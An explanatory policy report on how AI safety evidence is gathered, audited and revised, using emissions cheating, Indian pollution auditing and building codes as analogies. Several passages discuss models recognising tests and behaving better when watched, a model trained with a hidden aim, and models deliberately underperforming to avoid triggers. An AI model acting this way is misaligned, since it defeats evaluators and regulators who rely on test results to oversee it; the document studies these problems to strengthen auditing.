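A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common way of scoring the answers. In 2026, OpenAI audited two benchmarks that developers use to measure programming ability, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. In each SWE-bench Verified task, a model must repair a fault in a real program, and automatic checks decide whether the repair works. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. It found faulty checks that rejected correct repairs in at least 59.4 per cent of the tasks it examined, which is about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark.

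The audit, published in February, also found that frontier models had seen some of the tasks in training. The two problems make each other worse because a model that has memorized the original repair can reproduce incidental details that a faulty check requires. It can therefore score higher than a model that works out a correct repair of its own but omits those details. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability.

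OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, so its audit was well suited to finding correct repairs marked as wrong. It was much less likely to find wrong repairs marked as correct, which are more dangerous errors in a safety test. A standard that relies on a benchmark should require someone to check a random sample of the passes as well as the failures. It should also state who can withdraw the benchmark and what then happens to results based on it. Kingspan eventually withdrew three fire tests of its insulation, and the UK government's *Letter to building control bodies on the retraction of three tests* reminded fire specialists what to do about desktop assessments that relied on them.

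A sound test can also mislead if testers apply it to the wrong system, much as the result for the riveted panel was a poor guide to the cassette. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a company keeps many versions of its models, including internal ones with broader permissions than the public product. Auditors may correctly find that the public product is well controlled without examining a riskier version. The product can also change after the audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check that the model they tested is the one the company has released, for instance by comparing statistical patterns. They also want a finding to lapse automatically when a key assumption behind it no longer holds.

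### Cars and models that recognise a test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. In a laboratory test, a car runs on rollers, so its wheels turn while its steering wheel stays still. The software used signs like this to recognize a test, ran the pollution controls fully while it lasted, and weakened them on the road. Some cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

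More tests in the same laboratory would have given the same false result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the high emissions in 2013 by loading portable instruments into ordinary cars and driving them on public roads. European Union rules have required an on-road test for new types of car since September 2017, though officials had begun work on it before the scandal. Partly because portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, the rules at first allowed a car to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and later up to 1.43 times.

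An AI model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers deliberately wrote to detect emissions tests. The model's training data include descriptions of tests, and test scenarios often look artificial. In a 2025 experiment, Needham and colleagues had models classify conversation records as tests or real use. The best model did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Later that year, Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model's output mentioned a suspected test in more than a tenth of the conversations in one set of automated audits.

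Counting how often a model says it suspects it is being tested may miss many cases. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes work by Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that kept the tasks the same and changed only who the model seemed to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models were more cautious with people they took for employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer models no longer do. If models state fewer suspicions, they may therefore be recognising fewer tests, or only mentioning it less often.

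The effect on a sampling plan is easy to calculate if someone knows how often the model recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a share r of the test requests and behaves perfectly on those, but fails at a rate p on all other requests, including real ones. The failure rate in the test is then

(1 − r) × p

If a model recognises a share r of its tests and never fails those, its failure rate in testing is its failure rate in real use multiplied by 1 − r. A run of 299 trials without a failure shows with 95 per cent confidence that the rate in testing is below 1 per cent, so the upper limit for real use is 1 per cent divided by 1 − r. That limit is 2 per cent if the model recognises half the tests. It is 10 per cent if the model recognises nine in ten, and a tester would then need about 3,000 clean trials to bring it back to 1 per cent. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials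 is enough. Testers don't know r, so they can't correct for it with any confidence.

When a model may have noticed that it is being tested, evidence of what it can do is more reliable than evidence of how it tends to behave. A model that completes a difficult hacking task has the ability to do so, whether or not it noticed the test. But a model that refuses to help, or fails the task, could be responding to being watched. Claims that a model is safe mostly depend on such refusals and failures.

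Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models that know when someone is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, is less pessimistic. He says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of longer-term goals. That evidence makes one motive for hiding bad behaviour less likely, but a model could also behave better in tests because training rewarded it for doing so.

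The closest AI equivalent of an on-road test is examining a sample of a model's real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, tells Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it hasn't detected that it is being audited. Steinhardt objects that this doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. Both points seem right, since samples of real use can show whether the test results were a good guide, but that information could come too late for a model that might help someone make a weapon. The West Virginia researchers could also measure a car without asking Volkswagen, while the records of what a model does usually belong to its developer.

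Another approach is to look inside the model. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to use to represent being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, so the original results may have understated them. A standard could not yet require this test, because nobody can confirm that the researchers found every such pattern, and suppressing the patterns may disturb the model in other ways.

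### When factories paid their own auditors

In Gujarat, factories that could cause heavy pollution had to hire auditors to measure it and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years and barred an audit firm from staying with the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Even so, plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

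Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement for two years with the regulator's help. They randomly selected about half of 473 plants and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of the work. Other plants reported paying about 24,000.
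- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of these readings were only just below it, presumably because a very low one would have attracted attention. Auditors were 80 per cent less likely to make such a false report under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and comparing each firm's audits under the two gave a similar result, so the change probably wasn't due to honest firms replacing dishonest ones. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at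 the dirtiest plants.

The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues expect the changes to depend on each other. A well-paid auditor might still take a bribe if nobody repeats the readings, and repeating them achieves less if auditors can still win customers by being known as lenient. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. But certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence were already in place when nearly a third of the audits contained a false reading. California's new registry of AI auditors is unlikely to do much better on its own.

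### What AI evaluators say about their own position

AI developers also usually choose who tests their models and control the testers' access. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release. It received only four and had to reduce the scope of its work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research says that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

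Evaluators can depend on AI companies even when they aren't paid for their evaluations. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at the companies. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose in September 2026 to place evaluators inside the company, also has a separate business relationship with it to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools. None of this shows that either organisation has softened a finding. But evaluators can have a reason to be lenient without being told to be, as the Gujarat auditors did because plants could hire someone else.

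Evaluators who work inside a company see more, but may find it harder to criticise people they spend time with. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko the arrangement is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo shares the worry but insists that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe a similar trade-off in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. An internal audit department that reports to the board could see secrets that a company would not show outsiders, but it would be less independent. They found that outside checks on frontier developers at the time covered mostly narrow technical questions, such as whether a model could help with a cyberattack, and found little evidence of checks on how the company as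 a whole made safety decisions. Findings about a model also go out of date fastest, because new ways of attacking it keep appearing, while findings about who can stop a release may hold for longer.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit report is easy to misread if it doesn't state how much the auditors were allowed to see. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* to make this clear. The levels indicate how much confidence an audit deserves, unlike integrity levels in aviation, which are based on the harm a component could do.

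| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, with safety filters switched off if needed, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Anything the company hides |
| 2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to models' internals, samples of training records, safety cases and staff interviews | Careless practice, and favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems in areas they did not sample, and undisclosed training runs |
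| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; checks on the computer hardware, several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

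They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, and the dates they suggested, early 2027 for level 3 and late 2027 for level 4, were very uncertain. Level 4 would require tamper-evident records and ways to verify hardware, and it might eventually be used to check an agreement between the United States and China. Their cost estimates were similarly uncertain: $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the highest levels.

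By this scale, SecureBio's four days with Astra would fall short of even a typical level 1 audit, in which auditors also take most of the company's statements on trust. Part of the scheme's appeal is that auditors would have to report these limits. Readers could then distinguish a clean result based on three weeks of outside testing from one based on months of interviewing staff and repeating the company's own tests.

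An experiment Anthropic published in 2025 supports the emphasis on access. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only send the model requests and read its answers, and it failed. Four teams are too few to measure how much the access helped, but many outside evaluators today have about as little access as the fourth team did.

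The scheme is weakest on payment. Brundage and colleagues require auditors to be paid by someone other than the audited company only from level 3 upwards. At level 2 they ask for other safeguards, including disclosure of the contract terms, limits on how far an auditor depends on one client, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. But a central fund needs no new technology, so it could be set up before the access that level 3 requires is available. In Gujarat, a central fund was part of a package that improved reports based on simple air and water samples.

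### Copying the Gujarat arrangement

Repeating another auditor's measurements should be easier for AI than for factories. A factory's pollution changes from day to day, but a second team can run the same tests on an exact copy of the tested model if the developer keeps one and gives the team access. Repeating the tests would catch invented or carelessly scored results, but a second team that used the same flawed benchmark would repeat the first team's mistake.

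Paying auditors for accuracy is harder, because nobody knows what a correct audit of a frontier model would find. An oversight body could send auditors a model with a planted fault, as in Anthropic's experiment, and base their fees or licences on whether they find it. This would at least show which auditors miss obvious problems. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees auditors of American public companies, which could run these tests.

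Assigning auditors to developers at random works best when there are many interchangeable auditors. Only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI, according to Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that has campaigned for laws on independent verification. An expert in biology can't take over an audit of cyber abilities, and some auditors will have ties to the company they are assigned. Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer who helped develop Assurance 2.0, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have encountered the companies during their careers. For now, a regulator could choose the auditor from a short list of qualified firms, so that the developer doesn't make the choice.

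Paying auditors centrally is difficult mainly for political reasons. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform enacted anywhere that had fundamentally changed who auditors depend on, even after the accounting scandals and financial crisis of the 2000s. Companies that can choose their auditors have little reason to give up that choice, and a regulator would need legal authority to collect the fees.

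Truthful reports also have to reach someone who will act on them. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's water and electricity, and it reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. This probably explains why the dirtiest plants reduced their pollution the most. In most places, a frontier developer that receives an unfavorable report from an honest auditor can still decide for itself whether to release the model.

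## How are evidence requirements revised as knowledge changes?

Most evidence requirements change through routine committee work, though some changes follow a disaster, such as the British government's ban on combustible cladding after the Grenfell Tower fire. In the routine process, anyone can usually propose a change, a committee debates it, and a defined group votes. This takes years, so most bodies also have a faster route for emergencies. AI is a difficult case because a test can become useless in less time than an ordinary revision takes.

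### Routine revisions

The International Code Council (ICC), which publishes the International Building Code, revises its codes every three years. Committees first hold hearings and vote on each proposal. In the third year, the ICC holds a public comment hearing on all the proposals, followed by an online vote, according to *Code Development*, a guide from the US National Association of Home Builders.

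Anyone can submit a proposal or testify, but only government officials who work on building and safety rules and a few honorary members can cast the final vote. ICC's *Code Development Process* (2026) lists 4,239 official voters and 175 honorary members as of April 2026. Industry has more influence on the committees, where public safety officials hold a third of the seats, according to ICC's *The Code Development Process*. In 2019 The New York Times reported that a private agreement had given home builders four of the eleven votes on two important committees.

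The council's rules of procedure, ICC's *CP#28-05* (2005, last revised in 2021), require a proposal to include the exact new wording, an explanation of why the present rule is inadequate or too strict, technical support for the change, and evidence about its effect on building costs. The council doesn't process a proposal that lacks the cost information. But the rules set no minimum number or quality of tests, and the council doesn't vouch for the accuracy of what proposers submit. Someone who wants to change the rating required for a wall therefore only has to persuade the voters, without a fixed test like the one a manufacturer must pass to get a one-hour rating.

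NFPA (2012), the American fire-safety association, describes a similar process with more protection against any one group taking control. It revises each standard every three to five years, and a revision takes about two years. No interest group may hold more than a third of a committee's seats, and two-thirds of the committee must approve each change. Members can then amend the text at an annual meeting, but only if they joined at least 180 days earlier, which makes it harder for a group to recruit new members just to win a vote. The committee must also confirm any amendment that passes.

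If the responsible committee hasn't acted on an ISO standard within five years, a ballot goes automatically to all of ISO's national members, as the OECD explains. Members report whether they use the standard, whether their laws refer to it and whether they consider it technically sound. The committee's participating members then confirm, revise or withdraw it, according to ISO (2013). They can confirm it any number of times, so an outdated standard can remain in place for decades if nobody wants to do the work of replacing it. The European committees have the same three choices, but CEN's *Review of European Standards* advises against withdrawing a standard without a replacement unless the technology is obsolete.

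### Urgent changes

NFPA can issue a *tentative interim amendment* between editions. According to an NFPA notice, three-quarters of the committee must agree both that the change is technically sound and that it is an emergency. Sometimes the emergency is a clerical problem. Yee (2023), in *NFPA 1 Proposed Tentative Interim Amendment (TIA) No. 1711*, asked a committee to vote on changes to the fire code's rules for battery storage because the code quoted an old edition of another standard. The new edition had not been ready when the committee met. Committee members had two weeks to vote, and the public had less than eight weeks to comment.

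The ICC's equivalent amendment can correct an error, resolve a conflict between rules or address a previously unknown hazard. Two committee members must endorse it, and the ballots, public comments and waiting period take at least four months in total. The amendment then becomes an ordinary proposal in the next cycle, so a rushed decision gets a full review. If there is an immediate threat to safety, two-thirds of the ICC's board can amend a code at once, subject to a later vote of the members. Neither kind of amendment applies retroactively, and an emergency amendment becomes law only where the state or city adopts it.

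ASME, which publishes the boiler code, answers questions about the meaning of a rule with a formal *interpretation*. According to its training material, it uses a *case* to permit an alternative to a rule or early use of an approved revision. Anyone requesting a case must explain the need, the background and the urgency. According to ASME's *Code Cases*, a case takes effect as soon as ASME approves it and does not expire. Cases work well when a rule blocks a good design but are less useful when a rule allows a bad one, because a maker can ignore a permission it doesn't need.

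### The joints that cracked at Northridge

A magnitude 6.7 earthquake struck the Northridge area of Los Angeles on 17 January 1994. Inspectors later found brittle cracks where beams met columns in more than 100 steel-framed buildings. None of these buildings collapsed, and some looked undamaged until someone removed the wall coverings and fireproofing.

The joints met the Uniform Building Code, which California used. The code had approved a standard design in which the top and bottom of the beam were welded to the column and the middle was bolted. Engineers expected the steel to bend and stretch in an earthquake without breaking, but much of their evidence came from laboratory tests in the 1970s on beams smaller than those in many later buildings. Once the code included the joint, designers could use it without further tests, even as they chose deeper beams. In 1993, Michael Engelhardt and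 Ahmed Husain had published poor results from tests of such joints, but the code had not yet changed.

In September 1994, the code's publisher made an emergency change that removed the standard joint. Designers instead had to show by tests or calculations that their own joint could bend far enough. The Federal Emergency Management Agency paid for a research programme run by engineers and universities in California. The researchers found several causes of the cracking, including brittle weld metal, flaws in places that welders could not easily reach, and strips of steel, left in place after welding, that helped cracks start. The programme published interim guidance in 1995 and full guidance in 2000.

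The American Institute of Steel Construction wrote the new evidence requirement into its earthquake standard. A laboratory builds a full-sized joint and pushes the beam back and forth by increasing amounts. It measures the movement as a *drift angle*, the sideways movement of one floor relative to the floor below, divided by the height between them.

| Drift angle (radians) | Number of cycles |
|---|---|
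| 0.00375 | 6 |
| 0.005 | 6 |
| 0.0075 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 4 |
| 0.015 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.03 | 2 |
| 0.04 | 2 |

In frames designed for the strongest shaking, a joint must complete at least one full cycle at a sideways movement of 0.04 times the height between floors, while keeping at least 80 per cent of the beam's full bending strength. For floors 4 metres apart, that movement is 16 centimetres. At least two specimens must pass, and the test beam must be at least 90 per cent as deep as the one in the building, a rule that corrects a weakness of the 1970s evidence.

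Testing a new joint for every project would be expensive, so the institute published a list of proven designs in 2005. In one design, the fabricator cuts away part of the beam's edges a short distance from the column, so that the beam bends there before the weld breaks. A panel examines the test results before adding a joint to the list. Each entry limits features such as beam size, and a designer who exceeds those limits needs new tests. The old code had let designers use the approved joint on deeper beams without such tests.

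The 0.04 criterion is an estimate of how far buildings will sway. No later earthquake has tested the new joints as severely in a large American city, so the evidence for them still comes mostly from laboratories.

Existing buildings faced much more lenient requirements, because a new code normally applies only to new construction and major alterations. In 1995 Los Angeles ordered owners in the worst-hit areas to inspect steel-framed buildings and repair the cracks, but did not make them strengthen every old joint that had survived. The federal guidance on upgrading existing buildings was voluntary. Santa Monica went further in 2017 by requiring owners to strengthen such buildings, but gave them about 20 years to do it, so some old joints there could remain until the late 2030s.

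It took eight months to withdraw the bad rule, more than six years to publish full guidance on what should replace it, and eleven years to publish the list. Withdrawing approval from an AI test could be just as quick, but developers will have replaced their models many times before a committee finishes six years of research. Existing AI systems should be easier to deal with than existing buildings, because a developer can run a new test on an old model or switch the model off, unless it has published the weights.

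### Europe's late standards

In May 2023, the European Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act by 30 April 2025, a deadline the committees missed. In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already working on the standards would finish the six most delayed drafts. Working groups would still see each draft, and national bodies would still comment and vote on it in the public enquiry. If the enquiry result was positive, the committees could publish the standard without the final formal vote.

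The drawback of skipping the formal vote is that the committees don't deal with comments from the enquiry until the next version. A reviewer could therefore point out a real fault in a draft and see the draft published unchanged. The Commission still reviews the text before citing it, and a national body that thinks a fault is serious can vote against the draft. But if the Commission also misses the fault, companies that follow the faulty standard will have a presumption of conformity until the next version is ready. The boards said work on that version would begin immediately after publication.

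The standards and guidance came too late for the original timetable, under which most duties for high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, took effect six days before that date and postponed those duties because of the late standards and guidance. Listed uses such as recruitment got another sixteen months, and AI in regulated products got another year. The regulation also cites delays in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the law, and argues that keeping the old date would have made compliance much more expensive.

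The Commission originally proposed that the duties begin a set time after it confirmed that standards and other help were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Lawmakers kept only the dates. Companies now know when the duties start, but some standards may not be ready by then. Tying the start to the standards would have avoided that, but it would have given companies with experts on the standards committees a reason to work slowly. Fixed dates remove that incentive only if companies believe lawmakers won't move them again.

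### Updating the code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is easier to change than a harmonised standard because it gives no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through a formal legal act, on the grounds that their limited legal effect made formal approval unnecessary.

The timing of changes to the code is less certain. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting recommended a review at regular intervals, such as every two years, which would put the first review in July 2027. They also recommended continuing guidance from the AI Office between reviews and, in very rare cases, emergency updates that could take effect immediately. Their advice to the Commission did not set up a procedure.

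The experts warned that the test for who is covered will also become outdated. They wrote the chapter for roughly 5 to 15 companies, but by some estimates hundreds of models will pass the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations within a few years. Many of these will be well behind the most capable models. Unless the Commission raises the threshold or otherwise narrows the duties, the AI Office will have less time for the models that matter most.

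### How companies revise their own frameworks

A company can change its own safety framework much faster than a committee can change a code. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), updated in December 2025, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. All of them expect to make revisions, but only some set a schedule:

| Company | Scheduled review | Who decides on or reviews changes |
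|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Every six months | Its chief responsible AI officer |
| OpenAI | At least once a year | Its usual decision-makers, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind | At least once a year | Its corporate governance bodies |
| G42 | Once a year, by outsiders | Its executive leadership committee |

The law puts some limits on how developers revise their safety frameworks. Signatories of the European code reassess their frameworks every year, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. They must record how and why they changed it and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. California's SB 53 also requires a yearly review, and a large developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, though the justification does not need anyone's approval. The European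 code is slightly stricter because it requires a framework to remain at least "state of the art", which could rule out some loosening.

In a single revision in February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge that had been in its policy since 2023 to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards were not adequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company promised regular reports on risk and a published plan for improving its safeguards.

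Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Chris Painter of METR saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what AI could do. He also worried that, without a fixed point at which a company must stop, the danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm.

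Kaplan could be right that if one careful company pauses and the others don't, the most capable models will come from less careful companies. But a promise to pause matters most when a company has strong reasons not to, and competition is the main one. OpenAI had already said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If each company's commitments depend on what the others do, one company loosening its rules can lead the rest to follow.

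### How fast AI tests wear out

SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that OpenAI later audited, had a short useful life. When it was released in August 2024, the best score reported for OpenAI's GPT-4o was about 33 per cent. By November 2025 the best models scored about 81 per cent, and in February 2026 OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark.

At least 82 of the 500 tasks had faulty checks, so a model that repaired every program correctly could still have scored as low as 84 per cent. A score of 81 per cent therefore left less room for improvement than it seemed to. A standards committee that only watched for scores near 100 per cent would have noticed the problem too late.

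Eighteen months is half of the ICC's three-year code cycle and less than a third of the time before ISO's automatic review. If a committee had chosen SWE-bench Verified at the start of an ICC cycle, OpenAI would have abandoned it before the new edition came out. The ICC's four-month route for critical amendments would have been fast enough to replace the benchmark, but only if a good replacement already existed.

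When every model gets the top score on a test, the problem this causes depends on what the test measures. If it measures refusal of harmful requests, the result no longer distinguishes a safe model from one that has learned those particular requests. If it measures dangerous abilities, the test can no longer show that any of the models is harmless, although the result still prevents a developer from claiming that its model lacks those abilities.

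### Expiry dates, triggers and replaceable tests

The simplest remedy is to give evidence requirements an expiry date. ISO publishes technical specifications for subjects that aren't ready for a full standard. It reviews them after three years and recommends confirming them only once, so they last about six years. An AI standard could accept a named test as evidence for only twelve months unless the committee renewed it. The standard would also have to state what happens if the committee doesn't act. Developers should still have to show that their model is safe, even if the test has expired. A single fixed period won't suit every test, however. Twelve months is far too long for a test whose answers leak in the second month, and it may be too short for a laboratory trial with volunteers.

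Triggers prompt a revision when a specified event occurs, rather than on a set date. A committee could agree to replace a test once any model scores above 70 per cent, once someone finds the test's answers in training data, or after a serious incident that the test should have predicted. The Northridge earthquake acted as an incident trigger, and it worked quickly because the cracks were obvious once inspectors looked. However, an incident trigger acts only after something has gone wrong. A trigger based on a model's ability can act earlier, but it depends on measuring that ability correctly, and a model that deliberately does badly in tests would never set it off.

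A third approach keeps the duty fixed but lets the tests change. For example, a law could require developers to measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, while a government institute keeps a current list of acceptable tests. The institute could then change a test without anyone amending the law. But this gives the institute a lot of power, because an easier or harder test changes the requirement even if the pass mark stays the same.

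The institute can reduce this problem by running several older models on both tests. Suppose three models scored 40, 50 and 60 per cent on the old test of hacking ability and score 15, 22 and 31 per cent on the new one. If the old standard required extra safeguards at 50 per cent, the equivalent point on the new test is about 22 per cent. The comparison fails if the older models had been exposed to the old test's answers, because their old scores would then be too high. The institute should therefore prepare the new test early enough to make the comparison while the old one is still reliable.

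All three remedies need new evidence, and someone has to pay for it. Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen studied this problem in a 2010 survey of American health, safety and environmental rules. They used the term *planned adaptation* for programmes that commit in advance to reconsidering a rule and also work to produce the knowledge needed for that review. They found few examples. ISO's five-yearly ballot meets only the first condition, because it collects members' views but doesn't fund research.

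The US Environmental Protection Agency set its first limits for very fine particles in the air in 1997, when the evidence of harm was disputed. The law required a review every five years, and Congress funded a large research programme on the open questions. The review still finished late, and the agency did not cut the daily limit from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre until 2006, nine years after it set the first limits.

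For AI, planned adaptation would mean funding the next generation of tests when the current ones take effect. By contrast, federal money for research on the joints in steel buildings came only after the Northridge earthquake had cracked them.

### Codifying early or waiting

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that companies shouldn't wait for mature methods before making safety commitments. Other industries took decades to develop good risk management, and dangerous AI systems may exist before the AI industry does the same. He recommends continuing the research while publishing imperfect rules early, testing them and correcting them often, as technology companies do with their products. He accepts that such rules will often be poorly justified, but thinks critics should focus less on this and more on how often companies revise their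 frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list.

Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company soon after the essay appeared, but his argument is still a good one. Using a rough rule reveals problems that nobody would find by discussing it, such as a threshold that two teams interpret differently.

The usual objection to early rules is that they lock in bad practice. Including the approved steel joint in the code, for example, made further testing seem unnecessary. Karnofsky shares some of this concern. He warns that premature regulation, or even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be ill-conceived, which is partly why he prefers rules that everyone understands to be provisional. But companies build products, contracts and staff routines around a rule, and those that have paid to comply may resist changing it. An expiry date helps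 because supporters of the old rule then have to argue for keeping it.

A rule that is easy to revise is also easy to weaken. Anthropic's February 2026 change was an iteration of the kind Karnofsky describes, and a critic who only counted revisions would have recorded it as progress. It matters more whether a revision requires more or less evidence, and whether new knowledge or competition prompted it.

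Under the International Code Council's rules for building codes, anyone who wants to delete a requirement has to explain why it is inadequate or too restrictive, and people outside the proposer's company vote on the proposal. An AI standard could go further and make weakening a rule harder than strengthening it. A developer could add a safeguard immediately, but would have to show an outside body that removing one was safe. If a competitor lacked the safeguard, that would be a reason to extend the rule to the competitor, provided that someone had the authority to do so.
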